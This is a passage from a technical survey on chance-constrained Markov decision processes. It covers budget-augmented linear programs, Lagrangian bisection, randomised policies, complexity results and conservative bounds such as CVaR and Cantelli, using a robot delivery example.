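We add a new cost to the enlarged MDP, equal to 1 if the run ends with b below 0 and 0 otherwise. This cost's expected value is the violation probability, so the chance constraint on the original problem is an expected-cost constraint on the enlarged one, with limit δ.

The problem can therefore be solved by linear programming. Let x_h(s, b, a) be the probability that at step h the agent is in state s with b left and takes action a. The designer chooses these probabilities to maximise the sum of r(s, a) · x_h(s, b, a), subject to three sets of linear constraints: every x_h(s, b, a) must be non-negative; the probability of being in each enlarged state (s, b) must equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step (or, at the first step, its given starting value); and the probability of ending with b < 0 must be at most δ. The policy then takes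 action a in state (s, b) at step h with probability x_h(s, b, a) divided by the sum of x_h(s, b, a′) over all actions a′.

This seems to contradict a claim made throughout the literature, including in Lu and Yi's paper, that chance constraints on MDPs are nonconvex. Both claims are true because they concern different descriptions of a policy. The permitted set is nonconvex for robots that don't keep count, as the earlier example of the hilly and flat streets showed. Likewise, averaging the action probabilities of "fast, slow, slow" and "slow, fast, slow" street by street gives a policy that has two incidents in 1% of runs, although neither original policy can have two.

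Averaging the numbers x_h(s, b, a) of the same two policies instead gives a policy under which the robot goes fast on the first street with probability 1/2. On the second, it goes fast with probability 5/9 if it has had no incident and never if it has had one. It earns 4 on average, like the two original policies, and its violation probability is still zero. The robot can follow this policy only if it knows its remaining budget.

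The nonconvexity also returns when the designer describes the policy in some other way, such as by the weights of a neural network. Even if the network receives b as an input, q depends on products of action probabilities at successive steps. Ordinary expected-cost constraints are also nonconvex in the weights, although they are linear in the x's. A chance constraint therefore adds no new kind of nonconvexity once b is in the state, but it makes the linear program larger because every state is paired with every possible value of b.

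### Finding the right price

A second method avoids solving one large linear program. Planning under a bounded probability of failure is difficult because the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy (*Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams, 2018). A Lagrange multiplier λ removes this dependence. The designer drops the constraint, deducts λ from the reward if the run ends over budget, and solves the resulting unconstrained problem by ordinary dynamic programming. The penalty for a violation is then the same in every state, and the only remaining task is to find the right λ.

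In the street example, suppose the robot reaches the third street with one incident behind it. Going fast earns 1 more than going slow and adds 0.2 to the probability of a violation, so it is worthwhile if λ is below 5. If the robot has an incident on the first street, a similar comparison before the second gives 3.2 − 0.2λ for going fast and 2 for going slow (with λ above 5, so that it would go slow on the third). The robot should go fast if λ is below 6. Three policies result:

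- below λ = 5, always fast (reward 6, violation probability 0.104);
- between 5 and 6, slow only on the third street after exactly one incident (5.68 and 0.04);
- above 6, slow after any incident (5.44 and 0).

Raising the penalty λ never raises the violation probability. Suppose π is best at penalty λ and π′ is best at a higher penalty λ′. Write R and R′ for their average rewards, and q and q′ for their violation probabilities. Then R − λq ≥ R′ − λq′, and R′ − λ′q′ ≥ R − λ′q. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(q − q′) ≥ 0, so q′ is at most q. Bisection can therefore find the right penalty by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

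Schmid and colleagues start the interval for the Lagrange multiplier at 0 and give a formula for the upper end. In terms of rewards, the upper end is the highest reward minus the reward of the safest policy, divided by δ minus the lowest achievable violation probability. In the example, if the safest policy is taken to be the highest-reward policy among those that never exceed the budget, this is (6 − 5.44)/0.05 = 11.2. The midpoint, 5.6, gives the policy with violation probability 0.04, which is below the tolerance δ, so the right multiplier lies between 0 and 5.6.

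No single value of λ gives a violation probability of exactly 0.05, because the probability jumps from 0.104 to 0.04 at λ = 5. Schmid and colleagues therefore combine the policies from the two ends of the interval. At the start of each run, the robot picks "always fast" with probability (0.05 − 0.04)/(0.104 − 0.04) = 0.156 and the safer policy otherwise, then follows that policy to the end. The violation probability is then exactly 0.05, and the average reward is 5.68 + 0.156 × 0.32 = 5.73.

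After M halvings, this mixture falls short of the best possible reward by at most the length of the initial interval divided by 4 · 2^M. In the example, twelve halvings guarantee a shortfall of less than 0.001, although the mixture was already optimal after the first. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) first finds the optimal λ. Among the policies that are optimal for that λ, it then mixes the one with the best objective value and the one with the highest probability of safety. At λ = 5, these are again "always fast" and the policy with violation probability 0.04, which both score 5.48 after the penalty.

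Schmid and colleagues tested the bisection on a simulated vehicle that had to stay out of a forbidden area in the middle of the map, where costs were lowest. With a required safety of 60%, the method reached its target accuracy of one millionth after 20 iterations. The average cost was 4,122, compared with 5,822 for an earlier method that limits the sum of the per-step violation probabilities. The bisection was also slightly faster, because the vehicle's best behaviour after a violation doesn't depend on λ, so the method computes it only once.

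### Why randomising helps

The final policy in the street example is random. In an ordinary MDP this would be unnecessary, because some deterministic policy always does as well as any random one. Here the best deterministic policy earns 5.68, even when policies can use the whole history. Its violation probability is 0.04, and no deterministic policy has a violation probability strictly between 0.04 and 0.072. It therefore leaves a fifth of the tolerance unused, which only randomizing can use.

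An example in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* shows that the best policy can require randomization. An agent chooses once between an action that costs nothing and always ends unsafely, and another that costs 1 and ends safely half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the first action fails the requirement and the second exceeds it. The unique best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, which meets the requirement exactly at an expected cost of 0.5.

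Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its violation probability on one axis and its average reward on the other. Choosing at random between two policies at the start of each run can achieve any point on the line segment between them, because both coordinates are averages over runs. Choosing among all the deterministic policies can achieve any point in their convex hull. The best mixture lies on the edge of this hull, and every point on the edge lies on a segment between two deterministic policies, so two policies are always enough. Each additional budget with its own tolerance adds an axis, so m constraints may require m + 1 policies.

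This picture also explains why the method based on λ is exact when these mixtures are allowed. The best reward is then a concave function of the tolerance, and each point on its curve can be found with some value of λ. Without mixtures, the method can overestimate the best achievable reward. In the example, solving the penalised problem at λ = 5 gives an estimate of 5.48 + 5 × 0.05 = 5.73, which no deterministic policy reaches.

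The robot can wait until the third street to choose at random between "always fast" and the safer policy, because the two differ only there, after exactly one incident. This gives the last policy in the table above, which goes fast in that situation with probability 0.156. More generally, a linear program with one constraint besides the flow conditions has an optimal solution that randomises in at most one combination of state, budget and step.

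The timing of the toss may matter to people even when it doesn't affect the averages. If the robot tosses the coin in the morning, then on 15.6% of days it sets out with a policy whose violation probability is 10.4%, more than twice the tolerance. The constraint still holds, because the 5% limit applies to the overall probability, taken over both the toss and the randomness in the streets, but this may not reassure an operator who learns the outcome of the toss.

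Some designers will want a deterministic policy anyway, for example because it is easier to audit. This gives up the linearity and makes the problem harder. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, computes near-optimal deterministic policies for several kinds of constraint, including those on expected cost, by enlarging the state and rounding. Randomising matters less when the reward of the best deterministic policies is a smooth curve in δ, as it may be in a problem with continuous states. Schmid and colleagues note that if this curve is strictly concave, a single deterministic policy is optimal.

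### A coin toss in every state

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a policy that tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between two actions. The two actions and the probability of choosing the first depend on the current state. The policy needs no memory of the run so far, because its constraint differs from the one used up to now. Whenever the agent is in a safe state, the probability that it stays safe for the next T steps must be at least 1 − δ. The earlier constraint covers the whole run and applies only once, at the start.

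For each state s and action a, let Q(s, a) be the long-run reward from taking a and then following the optimal policy, and let S(s, a) be the probability of staying safe for T steps. Shen and colleagues show that the optimal policy's action probabilities in s maximise the average of Q while keeping the average of S at least 1 − δ. Each action is again a point on a plane, with coordinates S and Q, and choosing among actions at random gives a weighted average of their points. They first prove that some optimal distribution uses only finitely many actions. They then apply the supporting hyperplane theorem, which places the optimum on the edge of the points' convex hull, and Carathéodory's theorem, which reduces the number of actions to two. The result holds for continuous actions under mild conditions, such as a continuous reward function. When δ = 0, a deterministic policy is enough.

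The argument resembles the one for mixing two policies, but this constraint may need a random choice in every state rather than one for the whole run. It is also stricter. Suppose that in the street example the probability of ending over budget had to be at most 0.05 from every situation in which the budget had not yet been exceeded. After one incident, the robot could then go fast on the third street with probability 0.25, but it would have to go slow on the second. The best such policy based on the street and the remaining budget earns 5.53, compared with 5.73 under the whole-run constraint, and its overall violation probability is 0.018. The stricter constraint limits the risk in runs that have already gone badly, where the whole-run constraint permits a 20% risk.

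In the street example, no single policy is optimal in every state at once, which is a problem for the claim that such a policy exists. With one incident behind it and two streets to go, the robot does best (2.30) by going fast with probability 0.25 on the next street and then going slow on the last unless it has already exceeded the budget. But if it starts with only the last street left, going fast with probability 0.25 is better than going slow. The designer therefore has to choose which starting point to optimize for. Shen and colleagues' idea that two actions per state are enough seems more robust than the equation they derive it from.

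In a numerical example, a point must travel from one corner of a map to the opposite one, with dangerous regions in between. When the allowed violation probability was 17%, the flipping-based policy earned an average reward of 1.83, compared with 0.87 for the deterministic policy. The deterministic policy always took the detour, because crossing between the dangerous regions carried a risk of about 22%. The flipping-based policy sometimes crossed, and took a more cautious detour the rest of the time to compensate. Once the allowed probability reached 22%, the deterministic policy could cross too, and the flipping-based policy no longer had an advantage.

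For larger problems, Shen and colleagues train several policies with an existing algorithm, each under a different limit, and use a small linear program to choose the best mixture of at most two of them. They tested this with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and three related algorithms on two tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots, but with limits on expected cost instead of chance constraints. Mixing raised the reward where the curve of reward against cost limit was convex, and made no difference elsewhere. It also widened the error bars, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the noise in both component policies.

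The gains therefore reflect shortcomings in the original algorithms. If CPO had found the best random policy at each cost limit, the curve could not have had a convex stretch, because a mixture of two policies would already have filled it in. The procedure that Shen and colleagues publish also differs from their theory. Their linear program averages the rewards and safety probabilities of two policies, which is correct if the agent draws one of them at the start and keeps to it. The published procedure draws again at every step, which can raise the violation probability above that of either policy, as the blend of "fast, slow, slow" and "slow, fast, slow" showed.

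### Rounding continuous costs

Incidents come in whole numbers, so the remaining budget in the street example takes only a few values. Energy and money can take any value, so the designer has to round them to keep the table finite. Rounding to the nearest unit could lead the designer to accept a policy that breaks the constraint. Lu and Yi avoid this by rounding every cost up and the starting budget down.

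Suppose a robot has 100 units of charge and drives 13 legs that use 7.3 units each, for a total of 94.9. If the designer rounds each leg up to a whole number of units, each counts as 8 and the total is 104, so a plan that is within the budget appears to exceed it. With steps of 0.1 unit, each leg counts as 73 steps and the total is 949, which is within the budget of 1,000 steps.

When costs are discounted and the run has no fixed end, Lu and Yi also have to cut it off at some step H. They set aside part of the budget, τ, for everything that happens later. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost after step H is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), and it is enough to choose

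H = ⌈log(1/((1 − γ)τ)) / (1 − γ)⌉.

With a rounding step of η, the starting budget is (d − τ)/η units, rounded down, and an action at step h uses γʰc/η units, rounded up. If the rounded costs through step H stay within the rounded budget, the true costs through step H are at most d − τ. Costs after step H add at most τ, so the total is at most d. So every run that exceeds the true budget also exceeds the rounded one, and the violation probability computed with rounding is at least the true probability.

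How much too high depends on how often the total lands just below the budget. Rounding adds at most η at each of H steps, so with Δ = τ + Hη,

P(C > d) ≤ rounded violation probability ≤ P(C > d − Δ).

A policy whose costs usually stay well below d loses almost nothing. A policy that always costs exactly d meets the constraint with certainty but still fails the test, even in a deterministic environment. Good policies may well be like this, since an agent that maximises reward has reason to use the whole budget.

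A finer grid reduces this loss but enlarges the table. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 50 and τ = 0.1, the calculation has to cover 691 steps. If η = 0.001, Δ is about 0.79 and b takes about 50,000 values, so the table has about 34 million entries for every state of the original problem. A second budget of the same size would multiply the number of entries by another 50,000. Continuous states, such as those of a flying robot, also need a grid, and *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* derives bounds on how far this additional approximation can change a policy's safety.

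## Why large problems are hard even when the model is known

The budget table can reach billions of entries when costs need a fine grid or the agent has a second budget. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that avoids the table can find the best policy quickly in every case, because choosing actions under a budget includes some standard NP-hard problems.

### Packing a budget

Suppose a robot passes a fixed series of shops and can accept or decline one parcel at each. Parcel i earns vᵢ and uses exactly wᵢ units of charge. Nothing is random, so a chance constraint with δ = 0 requires the total charge used by the accepted parcels to stay within the budget d. Finding the most valuable set of parcels that fits is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length) would yield one for every problem in NP.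 McMahan and Zhu use this reduction to prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even with a single state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 units of charge, one parcel earns 9 and uses 6 units, and two others each earn 7 and use 5 units. The first parcel earns the most per unit, but a robot that accepts it has too little of the budget left for either of the others, so it earns 9 instead of the 14 it would earn from the other two. Three parcels have only eight possible combinations, which can be checked by hand, but 60 parcels have more than 10¹⁸.

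As with an anytime constraint, randomising doesn't help when δ = 0. A positive tolerance doesn't remove the difficulty, because the best policy accepts everything with probability δ and otherwise follows the best packing, which the designer still has to find. At δ = 0.05 this policy earns 0.05 × 23 + 0.95 × 14 = 14.45. By contrast, a limit on the average cost makes the problem easy, because the robot can take parcels in order of earnings per unit of charge until it has used up the average budget. Here it always accepts the first parcel and accepts one of the others 80% of the time, which earns 14.6.

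Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, gave a different reduction that puts the weights into the probabilities. Accepting an item of weight w lets the run survive with probability 2⁻ʷ, so a run that accepts several items survives with probability 2 to the minus their total weight. A lower limit on the survival probability is then an upper limit on the total weight. However, the knapsack problem is hard only when the weights are very large numbers, and 2⁻ʷ written as an ordinary fraction takes about w binary digits. The reduction therefore works only if the input may state probabilities as powers of two. Later proofs, described below, don't need this assumption.

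### When the table is small enough

Dynamic programming solves the knapsack problem quickly when the numbers are small. The table has

states × budget levels × steps

entries, which for the three parcels is 1 × 11 × 3 = 33. For a robot with 10,000 possible positions, 100 whole units of charge and 500 steps, it is 505 million. If the designer measures charge in thousandths of a unit, it is about 500 billion, although three more digits per cost hardly lengthen the description of the problem. Algorithms like this are called pseudo-polynomial: their running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers, but exponential in the number of digits. Xu and Mannor gave such an algorithm for MDPs with a chance constraint on the total reward. If each reward is a whole number between −K and K and a run has T steps, their enlarged MDP has about 2TK states for every original state.

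The table can be smaller if the agent can reach only a few of the possible totals. McMahan and Zhu build their table forwards from the first step, adding only the totals that safe actions can produce. This helps when costs are round numbers, because many sequences lead to the same total. When costs have many digits, almost every sequence gives a different total, and the number of totals can double at each step. In an experiment with parcels whose costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A version that rounds costs down to a grid handled 100 steps in 2 seconds, with a guarantee that no run would exceed the budget by more than 10%.

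### The probability of keeping one budget

When costs are random, even checking a policy can be hard. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, leave rewards out and ask whether any policy keeps the total cost within a budget B with probability at least τ. Costs are non-negative whole numbers written in binary, and probabilities are fractions. Haase and Kiefer also allow more complicated conditions, such as a total of exactly T. How hard the problem is depends on whether the agent has any choices to make (without them, the model is a Markov chain) and whether it can return to a state it has left.

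| Model | One budget | Any combination of limits on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Markov chain with loops | PP-hard, in PSPACE | PosSLP-hard, in PSPACE |
| MDP without loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP with loops | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | EXPTIME-complete |

PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time randomised program accepts at least half the time exactly when the answer is yes. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME is the class it can solve in exponential time. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. NP is contained in PP, PP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm,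 whether or not P = NP.

The first row concerns a robot with a fixed route. Suppose it independently meets a detour on each of n streets with probability 1/2, and the detour on street i costs wᵢ. The probability of keeping within the budget is the number of sets of detours whose total cost fits the budget, divided by 2ⁿ. Computing it exactly therefore requires counting these sets, which is harder than finding one. Haase and Kiefer derive their result from a related counting problem. Estimating the probability is easier. Simulating 10,000 runs gives it to within about one percentage point, which is enough to tell whether it reaches τ unless the two are very close.

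Loops let a model with a short description produce very long runs, whose probabilities can have exponentially many digits. PosSLP, the problem in the second row, asks whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. It is difficult because that number can also have exponentially many digits.

When an agent has choices, its best action can depend on past costs even if its only aim is to stay within the budget. Haase and Kiefer give an example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the first step cost 1, the agent should take the certain cost. If it cost 3, the agent should gamble, because the certain cost would exceed the budget. This policy succeeds with probability 3/4, while one that ignores the first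 cost succeeds with probability 1/2. If the agent could ignore past costs without lowering its chance of success, a computer could guess a short policy and check it with the method for Markov chains. Because the agent must respond to past costs, this approach does not work unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are the same.

The proof for MDPs without loops starts from a game in which a player and an opponent take turns deciding whether to add a number to a running total, and the player wins if the total equals T. Haase and Kiefer replace the opponent with coin tosses. A budget alone would give the player no reason to add anything, so they also give each unit of cost a small chance of ending the run at once in success, and they make any run that reaches the last state go over budget. The player's best policy is then to try to spend exactly the budget, and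 finding this policy is as hard as winning the game.

For MDPs with loops, the EXPTIME-hardness proof needs a condition such as "exactly T", and Haase and Kiefer leave the case of a single budget open. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove a closely related result in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*. They show that finding the first action that gives the highest probability of reaching a target within H steps is EXPTIME-hard when H is in binary. The step limit amounts to a budget of H with a cost of 1 per step. However, their theorem doesn't directly settle the open case in the table, because finding the best first action is a different problem from deciding whether the probability reaches a threshold.

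Balaji and colleagues also show that finding the best first action is EXPTIME-complete in ordinary MDPs with no constraint, so some of the difficulty of very long runs does not come from chance constraints. When the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the model, an unconstrained MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but adding a chance constraint makes the problem PSPACE-hard, even if the agent never visits a state twice.

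Calculating the best achievable value-at-risk, which is the smallest budget that suffices with probability τ, is about as hard as checking a chance constraint. Haase and Kiefer show that repeated halving finds this budget with only a polynomial number of yes-or-no questions about whether particular budgets suffice.

### Approximation with some slack

If the designer accepts small violations of the constraint, polynomial-time algorithms exist. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives one that returns a policy with at least the optimal reward and

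P(C > d + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

The slack applies to both the budget and the tolerance. With d = 100, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the total cost may exceed 100.01 on up to 6% of runs. It may also fall between 100 and 100.01 on all the other runs. That small excess is harmless for a battery but perhaps not for a legal limit.

McMahan's algorithm gives the agent an allowance for future violations, which the agent divides among the states it may reach next. Suppose the robot has an allowance of 0.05 and the next street is calm with probability 0.8 and stormy with probability 0.2. It can assign 0.01 to the calm case and 0.21 to the stormy one, because 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05. Once every state has an allowance, the constraint on whole runs becomes a condition on each step. But choosing the allowances is itself a knapsack problem, so the algorithm considers the possible next states one at a time and rounds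 the running sum after each. With S states and H steps, a rounding unit of ε/(1 + (S + 1)H) keeps the accumulated error below ε.

A polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow in practice. For a chance constraint, the states in this calculation must also include a rounded record of the cost so far. For one such constraint, McMahan's bounds combine to give a running-time bound that grows as H¹⁹S⁶/ε⁹, so doubling the run length H multiplies the bound by about 500,000. Actual running times may be much lower. In McMahan's test, the algorithm was faster than a textbook approximation method and almost always stayed within the budget, but the test was a knapsack problem with no randomness.

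For policies that may randomise, a simpler method gives a better guarantee. The designer rounds every cost down to a multiple of ε/H and solves the usual linear program on the resulting budget table. Rounding down never excludes a policy that satisfies the constraint, so the solution earns at least as much reward as the best such policy. The true total exceeds the rounded one by at most ε, so P(C > d + ε) ≤ δ, without relaxing δ. The table has polynomially many entries if no cost is too large, which McMahan also assumes. Xu and Mannor had already proposed rounding of this kind, so McMahan's claim to have the first polynomial-time algorithm for chance constraints seems too strong for randomised policies. McMahan's clearer advance is for deterministic policies, to which the linear program doesn't apply, and for problems that combine several types of constraint. McMahan's earlier algorithm for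 deterministic policies did not cover chance constraints.

A designer who can't accept any slack can tighten the budget and the tolerance by ε before running the algorithm. The resulting policy satisfies the original constraint, but its reward is guaranteed only relative to that of the best policy for the tightened problem. As with an anytime constraint, that best policy's reward can be much lower than the original optimum, and the tightened problem may have no solution.

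McMahan describes the result as the best possible unless P = NP. This claim is about the result's assumptions, not the powers in its running time. Some slack is unavoidable because Haase and Kiefer's results make it PSPACE-hard to decide whether any policy meets a single chance constraint exactly. Costs must also not be too large relative to the size of the model or the budget. McMahan and Zhu show that if costs can be that large and some are negative, achieving the optimal reward is NP-hard even with slack. Finally, the number of constraints must stay fixed as problems grow. Otherwise, each town on a map could have its own constraint requiring a visit, and finding a feasible policy would solve the Hamiltonian path problem, the NP-hard problem of finding a route that visits every town exactly once.

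Some researchers set the computational problem aside. Lu and Yi, for example, analyse how much data an agent needs when the transition probabilities are unknown, and they assume access to a solver for the planning problem. They state that they are not claiming a polynomial-time solver exists.

### Methods for larger models

Worst-case results don't rule out good performance on the problems designers face. Memory is often the first obstacle, because a budget table multiplies the number of states by up to the budget. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) presents three algorithms that avoid this. They come from probabilistic model checking, which uses software to verify properties of random systems. The first algorithm handles budgets in increasing order, starting from 0. If each step costs 0 or 1, the probabilities for one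 budget depend only on each other and on those for the budget just below, so the computer can discard the rest. The other two algorithms first merge each series of steps that cost 0 into the step of cost 1 that ends it. Every remaining step then costs 1, so a budget of b becomes a limit of b steps.

For the robot with 10,000 positions and 100 units of charge, this reduces the states in memory from about a million to not much more than 10,000. The calculation also gives the highest achievable probability of success for every smaller budget, which helps a designer choose a battery. The running time still grows with the budget, and costs with many digits are still a problem because a step that costs 73 becomes a chain of 73 steps. Fractional costs require multiplying all costs and the budget by a common denominator. The method is also less general, because it finds the highest or lowest probabilities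 and expected costs but not the highest reward under a chance constraint. A designer who also wants the policy still has to store an action for each state and remaining budget, or recalculate it during the run.

Chance-constrained dynamic programming, which Masahiro Ono and colleagues published in 2012 and extended in 2015, maximises reward under a limit on the probability of failure. They tested it on planetary landing and exploration. Like the bisection method described earlier, it searches for the right Lagrange multiplier, but it limits the expected number of failures rather than the probability of failure, so it can reject policies that satisfy the constraint. Ayton and Williams report that it has solved problems with up to millions of states. It can't handle much larger problems, because every trial value of the multiplier requires a pass through the entire model.

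Forward search avoids listing all the states by starting from the initial one and examining only futures that look promising. RAO*, an algorithm by Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), does this for agents that can't observe their state exactly. For example, a robot with a poor position sensor has to plan using a probability distribution over the places it might be. Its risk then includes the chance that it has already entered a forbidden area without noticing. RAO* uses one rule of thumb to estimate future reward and another to estimate future risk. Ayton and Williams say that it finds optimal deterministic policies quickly in very large problems if these estimates are good, but that good estimates are hard to construct for an unfamiliar environment. Whenever the search adds new states, RAO* may have to recompute the best policy, and in the worst case it examines every policy, so it isn't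 guaranteed to be fast. It also misses the extra reward that randomising can bring.

Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, tests each history (the sequence of states and actions so far) separately, which avoids weighing the branches of a policy against each other. If every safe history passes the test, the whole policy satisfies the constraint. With a fixed tolerance of 5%, one such test requires the survival probabilities of the steps along any safe history to multiply to at least 0.95. The policy's overall survival probability is a weighted average of these products, so it is also at least 0.95.

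Separate tests sacrifice some reward. Suppose half of all runs face no further risk, and the other half reach a state where a valuable action fails 8% of the time. Taking the action causes failure in 4% of runs overall, which is within the 5% tolerance, but the test at that state rejects it because its 92% success rate is below the required 95%. A planner that evaluated the whole policy could allow the action, because the safe runs offset the risky ones.

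In exchange, Vulcan can use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on those with good results so far. When a history fails the test, the algorithm deletes the action that led to it and continues searching. Vulcan also lets the designer raise the risk tolerance with the expected reward, as long as each further unit of reward raises the tolerance by no more than the last. Ayton and Williams had in mind an underwater vehicle exploring the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, which should approach dangerous rocks only for samples valuable enough to justify the risk.

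On problems small enough to solve exactly, Vulcan's policies fell short of the optimum by a few percent on average. Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that list every state, and over 10 times faster than heuristic search on large problems. On the largest problem, which had about 3.5 × 10¹³ states, it returned a policy in 3 minutes, but how far that policy was from the optimum is unknown.

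The number of states is also less comparable with Ono's millions than it seems, because in the problems that suit Vulcan, nearly every history leads to its own state. Thirteen steps with ten possibilities each give 10¹³ histories. Ayton and Williams expect Vulcan to do badly on small models with many loops and long runs, where a budget table works well. Stopping the search early also weakens the guarantee, because Vulcan may have checked the less likely branches for only part of the planned run.

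## Replacing the probability with an easier bound

A designer who can't build the budget table can change the constraint instead of the algorithm. A conservative substitute is a constraint that is easier to handle and guarantees the chance constraint, but also rules out some policies that satisfy it. Most substitutes require an upper bound on the violation probability q to be at most δ, which ensures that q is too. The designer can't use a policy whose bound exceeds δ, even if its q doesn't. The reward lost this way may be negligible or most of what the agent could have earned.

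### A convex curve above the step

The violation probability is the average of a score that jumps from 0 to 1 when the total cost C passes the budget d. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, replace this jump with a curve ψ that lies on or above it. The curve is convex, never negative and never decreasing. It equals 1 at zero and is higher than 1 to the right of zero. It follows that

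q(π) ≤ E_π[ψ((C − d)/w)] for every w > 0.

The width w sets how slowly the curve falls as C drops below the budget. Every width gives a valid bound, so the designer can choose the width that gives the lowest bound. Several well-known inequalities come from particular choices of ψ.

Take the bent line ψ(z) = max(0, 1 + z). If costs are never negative and w = d, the curve is simply C/d, and the result is Markov's inequality:

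q(π) ≤ E_π[C]/d.

Keeping this bound below δ means keeping the expected cost below δd. That is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so any method for constrained MDPs can handle it, but the limit is severe. With a budget of d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the average cost may be at most 0.5.

Other widths do better. With η = d − w, the bent line gives

q(π) ≤ E_π[max(0, C − η)]/(d − η).

The right-hand side is at most δ exactly when η + E_π[max(0, C − η)]/δ ≤ d. The minimum of this new left-hand side over η is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), so with the best width, the bent-line bound gives the constraint CVaR_δ(C) ≤ d.

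The exponential curve ψ(z) = eᶻ gives, with s = 1/w,

q(π) ≤ e^(−sd) · E_π[e^(sC)].

Nemirovski and Shapiro call the resulting constraint the Bernstein approximation. If C is a sum of independent costs, the expectation is a product with one factor per cost, which is easy to compute. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) describes the independence assumption as the real bottleneck. Costs in an MDP are usually not independent, because the state links each step to the next. For a fixed policy and a fixed s, one can still compute E[e^(sC)] backwards from the last step, multiplying by e^(sc) where the usual recursion adds c. This calculation doesn't need the total cost so far, but finding the best policy does, because another unit of cost raises e^(sC) more when the agent has already spent a lot.

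No curve in this family gives a tighter bound than the bent line. Suppose ψ has slope a just to the right of zero. A convex curve lies on or above its tangent, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, and since ψ is never negative, ψ(z) ≥ max(0, 1 + az). The slope a only rescales the width, which the designer is free to choose. Nemirovski and Shapiro conclude that CVaR is the best choice.

CVaR is the best bound only among those that average a convex function of the overrun, and it can still be far from the true probability for a particular policy. Policy C from the earlier comparison exceeds the budget of 10 on 5% of runs, but the lowest bound of this kind is 10%. CVaR is also not always the easiest constraint to use. Nemirovski notes that a closed formula for it seems to exist only when the random data take a moderate number of values, and that simulation becomes impractical when δ is very small. For independent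 data with known distributions, he describes a compromise that approximates the bent line with a sum of exponentials. This keeps the calculation easy and gives a tighter bound than a single exponential.

Nemirovski and Shapiro wanted convexity because it makes optimisation reliable. Their constraint is convex if the cost is a convex function of the plan for every outcome of the noise. Policies don't generally have this property, as the coin toss between two policies with equal CVaR showed. A designer who can keep the remaining budget in the state has little reason to use CVaR, because the exact chance constraint is then linear. The substitutes are most useful when the table is too large or the agent has to learn from sampled runs.

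### Bounds from the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost. For any t > 0,

P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting t = d − μ and requiring the bound to be at most δ gives

μ + σ·√((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d.

At δ = 0.05, the average cost must be at least 4.36 standard deviations below the budget. Varagapriya and colleagues use the same margin for random parameters.

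The inequality follows from a variant of the recipe that uses the parabola (1 + z)², which is also never negative and is at least 1 when the cost is above the budget. Its average depends only on μ and σ², and choosing the width that minimizes this average gives exactly Cantelli's bound. But the parabola also rises when the cost is far below the budget, so runs with unusually low cost raise a policy's bound.

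The parabola also shows how the constraints rank in strictness. Since (1 + z)² = 1 + 2z + z², it is never below max(0, 1 + 2z), which is a bent line. Cantelli's bound is therefore never lower than the one from CVaR, and

Cantelli-feasible policies ⊆ CVaR-feasible policies ⊆ chance-feasible policies.

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) reach this order differently. They use the fact that Cantelli's test is equivalent to limiting the highest CVaR among all cost distributions with the given mean and variance. They also note that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter.

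Markov's inequality can give a tighter or looser bound than Cantelli's. Suppose one run in a million costs 100,000 and the others cost nothing. The mean is 0.1, so Markov's bound on the probability of exceeding a budget of 10 is 1%. The variance is about 10,000, so Cantelli's bound is about 99%.

### What the margins cost

Policy D from the earlier comparison costs 8 with probability 0.97 and 11 with probability 0.03, so it exceeds the budget of 10 on 3% of runs. Its mean cost is 8.09 and its variance is 0.262, so Cantelli's bound on the probability of exceeding the budget is 0.262/(0.262 + 1.91²) = 6.7%. At δ = 0.05, the policy fails Cantelli's test but passes the CVaR test.

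Suppose instead that a run has 100 independent steps, each using 0.4 or 0.6 units of charge with equal probability. The total has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 60. A battery of 51.6 units is enough for at least 95% of runs.

| Bound | What the designer must know | Bound on q for policy D (true value 3%) | Battery needed for the 100-step run (true value 51.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
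| CVaR | the tail of C | 4.5% | 52.1 |
| Exponential | the average of e^(sC) | 18.1% | 52.4 |
| Cantelli | mean and variance | 6.7% | 54.4 |
| Markov | mean | 80.9% | 1,000 |

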